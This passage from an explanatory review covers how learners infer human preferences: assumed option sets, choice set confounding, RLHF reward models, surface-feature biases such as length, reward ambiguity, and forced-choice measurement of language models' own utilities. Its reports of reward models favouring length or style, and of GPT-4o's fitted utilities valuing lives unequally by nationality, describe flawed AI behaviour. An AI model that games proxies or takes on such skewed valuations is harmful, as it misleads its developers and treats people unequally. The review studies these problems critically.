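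They tested the remaining five combinations in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and some squares contain lava. The learner has to infer how much the person minds lava and each extra step. For each kind of error, they drew six random pairs of option sets in each grid, which made 24 cases. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her real set. One learner interpreted the path using that set and another using the wrong set, and each then chose its own path.

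Freedman and colleagues measured the difference in *entropy*, which is higher when a learner's beliefs are more spread out. They also measured *regret*, the reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Regret is negative when the error helped.

| Learner's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | yes | too confident | 0.04 |
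| Too long | yes | not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Partly right | yes | too confident | −0.001 |
| Too long | no | not confident enough | 0.228 |
| Partly right | no | no clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half the average.

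In those disasters, the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose Ruth's bicycle has a puncture and her neighbour is away. She can take a bus that will make her 40 minutes late or walk and be an hour late, and she takes the bus. Her employer thinks she could also have cycled and been 20 minutes late, or accepted a lift and been on time. He considers two hypotheses, equally likely at first: every 20 minutes of lateness costs her 1 unit of reward, or it gains her 1. With β at 1, his conclusion depends on his list:

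| Options the employer assumes | Probability that Ruth dislikes being late |
|---|---|
| Bus, walk (her real options) | .73 |
| Bus, bicycle, lift | .12 |
| Bus, bicycle, lift, walk | .27 |
| Bus only | .50 |

The second list is the dangerous kind because it contains two better options she did not have and omits the worse one she turned down, so her choice looks like the worst available. Adding the walk makes his error smaller because the list then includes something she avoided.

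The first two rows of the experiment's results are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Suppose the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets. If the learner loses some reward by assuming the first set when the second is real, it gains exactly that much by assuming the second when the first is real. An error can help because it may make the learner more confident in a true hypothesis than the evidence warrants. The average regret is zero if the two mistakes are equally likely, but that condition is demanding. If designers habitually assume people have more options than they do, one mistake will be much more common than the other, and the gains and losses need not cancel.

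Freedman and colleagues also tested one error with a realistic cause. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, and its list of the person's options included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The best path the person actually considered was long and crossed lava. This one extra option led the learner to badly wrong beliefs, with a regret of 0.666. The learner was also less confident than it should have been, by 0.614 on the entropy measure.

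This is early work in toy environments with no human participants, and the paper acknowledges that drawing option sets at random is unrealistic. It tentatively advises designers to assume a large option set, so that the learner is less likely to miss the options the person rejected.

### Giving people credit for their limits

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. In its main example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are difficult, so even the person's best attempt spills some coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

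Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's options becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. Ruth's employer likewise learns nothing when he thinks the bus was her only option. They also prove that overestimating makes a robot too confident and underestimating makes it too cautious. Freedman and colleagues, however, found that short lists of options usually made the learner too confident.

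The proofs assume that the person always picks the best available option. Her choice therefore rules out every goal that another listed option would serve better, so a shorter list cannot rule out more goals. The learner in Freedman and colleagues' experiment allows for mistakes, so this guarantee does not apply to it. In Ruth's case, cutting the list from four options to three makes the employer more confident in the wrong answer, while cutting it to one leaves him with no opinion.

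Which options the learner leaves out therefore seems to matter more than how many it leaves out. Jonnavittula and Losey's method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones that the person could probably have given, such as the same movement with small slips, with fewer commands, or with the joystick held steadier. These alternatives resemble the walk that Ruth turned down. Most of them spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

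Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm, whose controls prevented them from showing exactly what they wanted. The method estimated their goals more accurately than a standard method that assumes people can demonstrate anything, and the students preferred the results. The study is small and covers the situation the method was designed for. The method would probably misinterpret an expert who spilled a little coffee on purpose.

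Watching people for longer does not reliably reveal their limits, because people who are trying to teach a robot rarely demonstrate the worst they can do. Suppose someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

### Options that depend on the chooser

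A learner can know everyone's options exactly and still go wrong if people with different tastes face different options. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this problem *choice set confounding*. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Some people can also choose a fish, but this has no effect on how often either group chooses a dog. Three quarters of the cat people see only cats and dogs, while three quarters of the dog people see all three animals. For 320 people, the numbers are:

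| | Cat people | Dog people | Number who choose a dog | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered cat or dog | 60 | 60 | 15 + 45 = 60 | 50% |
| Offered cat, dog or fish | 20 | 180 | 5 + 135 = 140 | 70% |

No one's choice depends on the fish, and 62.5% of the whole population would choose a dog from either set. But it looks as if adding the fish raised the share who choose a dog, which would violate regularity. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if every individual is consistent.

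Tomlinson and colleagues argue that differences between travellers explain some apparent menu effects in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Researchers often use these surveys to test models of such effects. The researchers who prepared the data had worked out each person's options from their circumstances. For example, they counted walking as an option only for people who lived within four miles of their destination. A model in which the available options influence preferences fit both surveys significantly better than a standard model, but the improvement was no longer significant once Tomlinson and colleagues allowed for differences between travellers.

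If the factors that determined each person's options are known, the learner can correct for them by *reweighting*. In the pet example, a cat person had a 3/4 chance of being offered only cats and dogs, and a dog person had a 1/4 chance. Among the people who got this offer, counting each cat person 4/3 times and each dog person four times changes the totals from 60 and 60 to 80 and 240, which restores the population's proportions. The share choosing a dog is then the correct 62.5%.

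Tomlinson and colleagues applied this method to hotel bookings on Expedia. If a site already shows people hotels that suit them, they may well book the cheapest, which makes them seem more concerned about price than they are. Reweighting greatly reduced the estimated effect of price. Reweighting works only if the recorded information explains who saw which hotels, and if everyone had some chance of seeing each set. The alternative is to include people's characteristics in the model of their preferences, but those characteristics must then account for their tastes, and length of stay and number of children probably don't. The Expedia data also contain no choices among randomly assigned hotels against which to check the correction.

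The same problem affects chatbot training, because users write their own prompts and their goals influence which responses they compare. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines this in experiments where the learner is given the users' objectives, and leaves open what to do when those objectives are unknown.

### When an annotator sees more than two answers

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators choose between responses to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices by scoring the responses. The developers then adjust the chatbot to give responses that score highly. The options on an annotator's screen are known, but training the reward model still requires an assumption about how they affect the choice.

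Reward models usually assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which failed in the example of the red and blue buses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can make a reward model favour the less popular answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each annotator sees two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers get 30% each and the other gets 40%, so the reward model scores the minority's answer higher. With one answer of each kind, the split would have been 60% to 40% and the ranking correct.

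Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on choices between one answer of each kind correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. When it was trained on choices among one concise answer and three informative ones, it predicted fewer than half. The experiment covers only one prompt and a deliberately unbalanced set, but the result is expected, because three informative answers sharing 70% of the choices each get, on average, less than the concise answer's 30%.

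The standard method of training on pairs largely avoids this failure, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that developers who use longer lists could convert each choice into several pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. One appears in their own experiment, where annotators choose among one concise answer and three informative ones. Out of 100 annotators, 30 pick the concise answer, each placing it above three informative ones, which gives it 90 wins. The other 70 pick an informative answer, each placing it above the one concise answer, which gives the informative answers only 70 wins, so the concise answer still comes out ahead. If annotators ranked all four answers, the informative ones would win by 210 to 90.

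Some other methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. "Inclusive learning" is meant to make a chatbot give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. In Xu and colleagues' simplified model, if the majority's answer can be phrased in 10 ways and the minority's in 100, the chatbot gives the majority's answer only 13% of the time. They expect the method to favour long answers, because those can be phrased in more ways.

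### The answers an annotator never sees

More recent work has found that even the result of standard training on pairs can depend on which other answers are in the dataset, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, training ranks the answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset. The choice of answers to include can change this ranking when annotators have different values, but not when they share the same values and differ only by Boltzmann noise.

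Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40 prefer B. The developers then add C, a clumsier version of B. All 100 annotators prefer B to C. The 60 who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, and the other 40 prefer C to A.

| | Average win rate with A and B | Average win rate with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70% |

B now has the highest reward, although no annotator has changed their mind or seen more than two answers at once. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports such a reversal in a simulation. Adding a third response moved almost all of the trained model's probability from the majority's favourite to the other original response. A training method based on a different voting rule kept the majority's favourite with or without the third response. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce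 each comparison to the majority's verdict before training. The ranking then depends on how many comparisons an answer wins, which would keep A ahead of B here.

Near-duplicates are a particular concern because language models produce many of them. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can substantially change the rewards that standard training assigns. They also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after they added near-copies of some descriptions. The rewards barely changed when they applied their solution, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. However, they designed the example to show the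 problem, and they say it is not evidence of how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. Developers who want to know whose preferences they have learned therefore need these longer rankings and a model of choice that can handle them.

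Another missing option is to give no answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that annotators must respond even when they have no preference, and that survey answers change greatly when people can say "I don't know". In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have had real but unstable preferences, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have abstained.

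A dataset of pairs can also come from choices among many more answers. Developers often generate several responses, have a person or a model pick the best, and record it as the winner over one of the others. The reward model is then trained as if a choice from, say, eight options were a choice from two. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what the reward model learns if a single true reward determines every pick. In the version easiest to analyse, the rejected answer is a separate random draw, and the learned reward ranks all the answers correctly. The common practice of rejecting one of the losing candidates approaches this result as the number of candidates grows.

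The gaps between the rewards, however, depend on the number of candidates. Take an answer that is better than 90% of what the chatbot produces and another that is better than 50%. When there are many possible answers, the formula makes the gap between their rewards about

(N − 1) × ln(0.9 / 0.5)

where *N* is the number of candidates. That is 0.59 for two candidates and 4.1 for eight. If the developers then train the chatbot with the usual formula, at a strength of 1, the better answer becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to the other in the first case and 61 times as likely in the second. Nobody's preferences differ between the two cases, and a developer who kept only the winning and losing answers could not tell how much of the gap came from the number of candidates.

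## Using a learned preference in a new setting

A person's choices may fit several goals even when the learner knows exactly which options she had. Suppose every fast tram on Ruth's line has free seats and every slow one is full. She nearly always takes the fast tram, which could be for the speed or for the seat. The reason doesn't matter until she moves to a part of town where the fast trams are the crowded ones. An assistant that books her travel there will need to know whether she cares more about speed or a seat, which it cannot learn from her old journeys.

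### Two features that always come together

Take four kinds of tram and three hypotheses about what each is worth to Ruth:

| | Only speed matters | Only a seat matters | Both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a seat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast, standing | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow, with a seat | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow, standing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant starts with a probability of one third on each hypothesis and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. On the old line, Ruth only chooses between a fast tram with a seat and a slow one without. The gap between them is 2 under every hypothesis, so her chance of taking the fast tram is 88% under each. Her choices therefore leave the probabilities at one third, even after a thousand mornings.

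On the new line she has to choose between standing on a fast tram and sitting on a slow one. The three hypotheses now give the fast tram a probability of 88%, 12% and 50%. A single choice here teaches the assistant more than all the old ones:

| What the assistant has seen | Speed | Seat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of choices on the old line | .33 | .33 | .33 |
| One choice of fast and standing over slow with a seat | .59 | .08 | .33 |
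| Two such choices | .75 | .01 | .24 |
| One choice of fast with a seat, from all four trams | .31 | .31 | .38 |

As the last row shows, the assistant needs to see Ruth give up either speed or a seat to get the other. If she is offered every combination, she will probably choose the one with both, and the assistant will learn very little.

Until then, its forecasts for the new line depend entirely on what it assumed at the start. If it had given "only speed matters" a probability of 80% and split the rest evenly, it would put the probability that she stands on the fast tram at 77%, and that figure would be the same after a thousand mornings on the old line.

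### What language models infer from paired features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment. By coincidence, these are all family doctors. An assistant that inferred a preference for family medicine would steer the patient away from specialists who explain things well. The benchmark tests which kind of preference language models infer when the examples support both equally.

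In one case, a user choosing between AI tools for legal work always picks a tool that avoids harm and reports often over one that corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The model reads up to 40 such choices, then predicts whether the user would pick a tool that avoids harm but reports only when necessary or one that corrects past errors but reports often. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of these test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's preferred value, in this case avoiding harm. The rate is 1 if the model always follows the value and 0 if it always follows the surface feature, in this case frequent reporting.

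The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and fidelity, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate candidate pairs and kept those that crowdworkers rated as shallow and widely applicable, with neither side clearly better. They combined values and features in 400 ways across eight fields, including healthcare and finance, and tested each model on 12,000 questions. In a smaller follow-up, they changed the prompt, either asking the model to reason first or telling it to follow the user's underlying values when these conflicted with shallow preferences.

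| Model | Standard prompt | Reason first | Follow the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

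The overall score was 0.30, and all nine models did significantly worse than guessing, which would score 0.50. Larger models scored slightly lower than smaller ones overall, though the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five comparisons within a family. Scores were highest for tradition (0.51) and universalism (0.42) and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. The number of examples made almost no difference, with a score of 0.31 for the fewest and 0.30 for 40. This is what one would expect if each new example, like each of Ruth's mornings on the old line, fits both explanations as well as the last.

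A low score on the standard prompt is not exactly a mistake, because the users are fictional and nothing in their choices makes the value a better explanation than the surface feature. Someone who has picked frequent updates 40 times may simply like frequent updates. The score is better understood as a measure of which explanation the models default to when the choices fit both, and they mostly default to the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable, and describe the perfect pairing of value and surface feature as a worst case.

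Even when the models were explicitly told to follow the values, they averaged only 0.33. Yet when the researchers stated which value a user preferred, language models picked the matching option 95% of the time, and people did so 91% of the time. This suggests that the models have trouble working out which value lies behind a series of choices, perhaps because a surface feature such as "frequent updates" is easier to spot in a text than a value such as "avoids harm". When the models reasoned first, they often mentioned the surface features, and their scores fell to 0.25.

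Ashkinaze and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. The researchers told the human participants the user's values too, so the study doesn't show whether people would beat 0.30 if they had to infer the values themselves. The models only read the examples in a prompt, and training them on the examples might produce different results. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

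### Surface features in real preference data

The pairing is looser in the data developers use to train reward models, but still strong enough to cause problems. Length is the best-known example. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, which often do contain more, so a reward model can predict their choices fairly well by rewarding length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning then greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

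Removing the influence of length has drawbacks, because people sometimes want a longer answer. The same paper cites an experiment in which two methods of removing it made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that a model that controls for length measures something different, namely which of two equally long answers people would choose. The adjustment also removes any real quality that correlates with length.

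Length bias does not always run in the same direction. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave much lower scores to longer answers to mathematics problems. Separating the features that cause people's preferences from the other features made the rewards much less sensitive to length.

Developers can also add comparisons that break the pairing. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in some surface feature. A tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence against rewarding length, much as a choice on the new tram line is evidence about seats. But the developer has to know which feature to vary, and some are easy to miss. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models may favour the writing styles of particular chatbots. On average, the association accounted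 for about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers, but for 4–16% with individual models.

A reward model can have these faults and still do well on new examples from the dataset it was trained on, where the features remain paired. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, therefore trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others about the same quality. A small model learned from the original preference labels, then labelled new data to train a larger model. One larger model beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another.

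Le and colleagues improved transfer by keeping the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before this training. Their method was the best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one model trained this way on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its teacher by 0.33 points on that dataset and trailed it by 2.61 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Surface features may not explain all of these failures, since the annotators of two datasets may want different things.

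Transfer was also limited in other tests. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could identify the response that suited a particular user's preferences, and the best model succeeded 49.27% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on four datasets and tested them all on one. The results supported its theory that good transfer requires both large gaps between the learned rewards and training comparisons that cover those in the test.

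### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much for several kinds of data by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same observations. The data can identify the right group, but not which function in it is correct. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same decision. For example, an assistant that only ever books trams on Ruth's old line can use any of the three hypotheses.

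Certain differences between rewards are harmless everywhere. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*, and let γ be the factor by which the person discounts each later step. Give every state any number Φ, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change, called *potential shaping*, adds a bonus when the person reaches a state and subtracts it when they leave. Over a whole course of action, the bonuses cancel except for a constant that depends on where the person starts. We therefore can't tell R from R′ by observing the person's choices, but this doesn't matter, because the same actions are best under both in any environment.

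Differences that cancel only on average are more dangerous. Suppose Ruth boards whichever tram comes first, and on the old line it is equally likely to be fast or slow. A fast tram is really worth 4 to her and a slow one 0, so boarding is worth 2 on average. Many other pairs of values have the same average, but they come apart on a line where three trams in four are fast:

| Value of fast, slow | Boarding on the old line | Boarding on the new line |
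|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 (the truth) | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| −22, 26 | 2 | −10 |

An assistant that has only seen Ruth decide whether to board cannot tell these rows apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that one can pick any average value for each action whose possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, and some reward function will produce those values there while fitting all the old data. But a small change in the probabilities has much effect only if the rewards are very large, so a learner that rules out extreme rewards has some protection.

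The proof applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads, and to data that depend only on the average. Choices between actions depend only on the average, but comparisons between completed journeys do not. If the assistant asked Ruth to compare a fast ride she had taken with a slow one, her answer would rule out the second and third rows. Skalse and colleagues show that the learner can recover the reward for everything that can happen in the old environment if it has unlimited comparisons of this sort, including comparisons between parts of journeys, and if mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The comparisons would still provide no information about things that can't happen in that environment.

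Observing people in several environments also helps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features, one of which leaves more rewards possible than the other purely because of its layout. In the experiments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the more diverse the environments were, the more learners that saw only one of them plateaued despite further demonstrations. The paper's method chooses which environments to observe. When the environments differed in irregular ways, it mostly chose those whose lessons carried over well to the others and the one least like the rest.

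If no second environment is available, the learner can assume that the reward has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such assumptions to learn rewards in one grid world. The learned rewards produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in another grid world, which had extra barriers and squares where the agent got stuck 80% of the time. This is encouraging, but it depends on the true reward having the assumed structure.

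### Preferences and mistakes

All of this assumes that the learner knows how Ruth's preferences lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

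Three such explanations would fit everything Ruth ever does:

- she wants nothing, and her planner is a fixed list of what to do in each situation;
- she wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and she always picks what she wants;
- she wants only to avoid doing whatever she in fact does, and she always picks what she wants least.

Watching her in more environments would not rule any of these out. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy an assistant might follow, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

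The obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Running a planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that description, which puts them close to the minimum. One can also reverse any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

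(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so both explanations predict the same behaviour and have nearly the same length. Someone who likes fast trams and chooses well looks the same as someone who hates them and always chooses badly, like the man in Rubinstein and Salant's example who picks whatever makes him least happy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is considerably longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine. This part of their argument is weaker. Real wants and real errors produce human behaviour, so the realistic account might be the shortest way to generate it, with the degenerate accounts slightly longer. Reasoning like theirs would also imply that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the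 universe. But this objection does little to rule out reversal, since a few extra lines are weak evidence of whether someone loves or hates what she chooses.

The assistant can reject the reversed explanation if it makes the modest assumption that Ruth usually does better by her own standards than she would by choosing at random. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will allow a learner to infer the rest. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

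*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tried this in a simple grid world. Its model assumes that people may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to the present, and it infers these errors together with their preferences. The same few actions often fit several explanations. If Ruth leaves her bicycle at home, she may prefer the bus, believe she has a puncture, or have given in to a moment's laziness. The model can capture the range of explanations that people offer, which seems better than a confident guess. But behaviour alone can't confirm that its list of possible errors is right.

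### Reading an instruction in its setting

Goals that a designer writes down can fail in new settings, just as goals inferred from behaviour can, because people write goals with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who tells a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her instructions don't mention lava. A robot that treats her instructions as complete may drive through lava to reach the target.

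Inverse reward design treats the stated goal as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer tends to state goals that would work well in the setting she had in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal, setting) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in that setting)

Suppose the stated goal gives lava a value of 0. If the intended setting contains no lava, that statement is equally likely whether lava's true value is −100, 0 or +100, so a robot that started by giving the three values equal probability still does. This uncertainty is not enough to make the robot avoid lava, because the values average 0 and a robot that maximised expected reward would act as if the stated value were correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible goals, which leads it to go around the lava.

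In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took its goal literally. One test reproduced the problem of Ruth's trams. Two sensors always agreed in the setting the designer had planned for, but in the new setting, one sensor registered some squares as the target while the other registered them as grass. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. It had more trouble when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava could then be mistaken for one of these.

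The simulations involved no human designers. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask follow-up questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate goal for each of several environments, and combines these goals as independent evidence about a single true goal. If one of the environments contains lava, the designer has a reason to mention lava.

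### Written instructions or past choices

People who delegate tasks to AI agents have the same difficulty. A traveller who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a ticket with a very long layover because she did not think to rule one out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate their preferences better through instructions like these or through their past choices.

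Their 267 American participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. While still able to see these choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and any of its choices could determine their bonus. They then made their own choices from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices, using either a participant's earlier choices or the written instructions.

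| Information the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small. An agent given only two choices did as well as one given instructions if the choices came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal Allais-type reversals. The participants' wording seems to be the main problem, since instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices did almost as well as the choices. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against the participants' 239. A standard expected utility model did as well as the agent given all 13 choices, at 75%.

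Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among people who never showed an Allais-type reversal, the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Each reversal, up to a maximum of four, was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more complicated attitudes to risk find them harder to put into words. When the two agents differed in accuracy, only 56% of participants had picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

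The experiment probably favoured past choices, because Ellis and Huang designed the new lotteries to be similar in structure to the old ones. Of the seven easy and hard pairs, two had ten times the stakes and the rest changed only slightly. The six pairs meant to reveal Allais-type reversals changed more, with different probabilities and a safe option that was no longer certain. But participants still chose between the same kinds of lottery, so the result is weak evidence about a larger change, such as Ruth's move to a new tram line. The assistant would learn more about that change from Ruth saying "I'd rather stand than be late" than from a thousand mornings of her past choices.

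An agent can use both choices and instructions, but it must then decide what to do when they conflict. Claude's predictions from choices and from instructions disagreed in 25% of cases. When it had both sources, it sided with the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4, which gave similar results in the main comparison, did so only 49% of the time.

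## Measuring what AI models prefer with forced choices

An AI agent that acts for someone may have preferences of its own. Researchers mostly measure a language model's preferences with *forced choices*, questions that allow only the listed answers and don't let the model abstain or express indifference. They ask a model thousands of these questions and fit a utility scale to its answers. The scale predicts answers to further questions of the same kind quite well, but there is much less evidence that it predicts what the model does in other situations.

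### From answers to a utility scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure AI models' preferences with forced choices. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and counted how often a model picked each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some, focusing on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had rarely compared.

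They then assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that it picks *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a model picks $500,000 over a kayak 97.7% of the time, the averages differ by 2. If it picks the kayak over a horse 69% of the time, they differ by 0.5. The model should then pick $500,000 over the horse 99.4% of the time, because the gaps add up to 2.5. If such predictions hold for pairs the researchers left out of the fit, one scale describes the model's answers well.

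The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also answered more decisively, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utility of the prizes. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate utilities from a model's internal activity, and these estimates were more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

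Coherent answers are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because a utility scale would also perfectly fit the answers of a program that always picked the outcome that comes first in the alphabet. Mazeika and colleagues can rule out anything that crude. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed the questions within software engineering logs, so the models were clearly responding to what the outcomes meant. But all these variations were still forced choices, so they couldn't show how much the ranking depended on having to choose.

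### Ten lives for one

This matters most for the paper's most disturbing result. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and used the curves to work out how many lives in one country GPT-4o treated as equal to one life in another. They report that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Even a slight bias can produce a large exchange rate if the number of lives barely affects the model's choices. If the two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, a rate of ten to one means that GPT-4o favours one Japanese life over one American life exactly as strongly as it favours saving ten Americans over saving one. If *a* is 0.2 and every outcome has a variance of 1, the model would choose the Japanese life 63% of the time, and it would choose to save ten Americans instead of one equally often.

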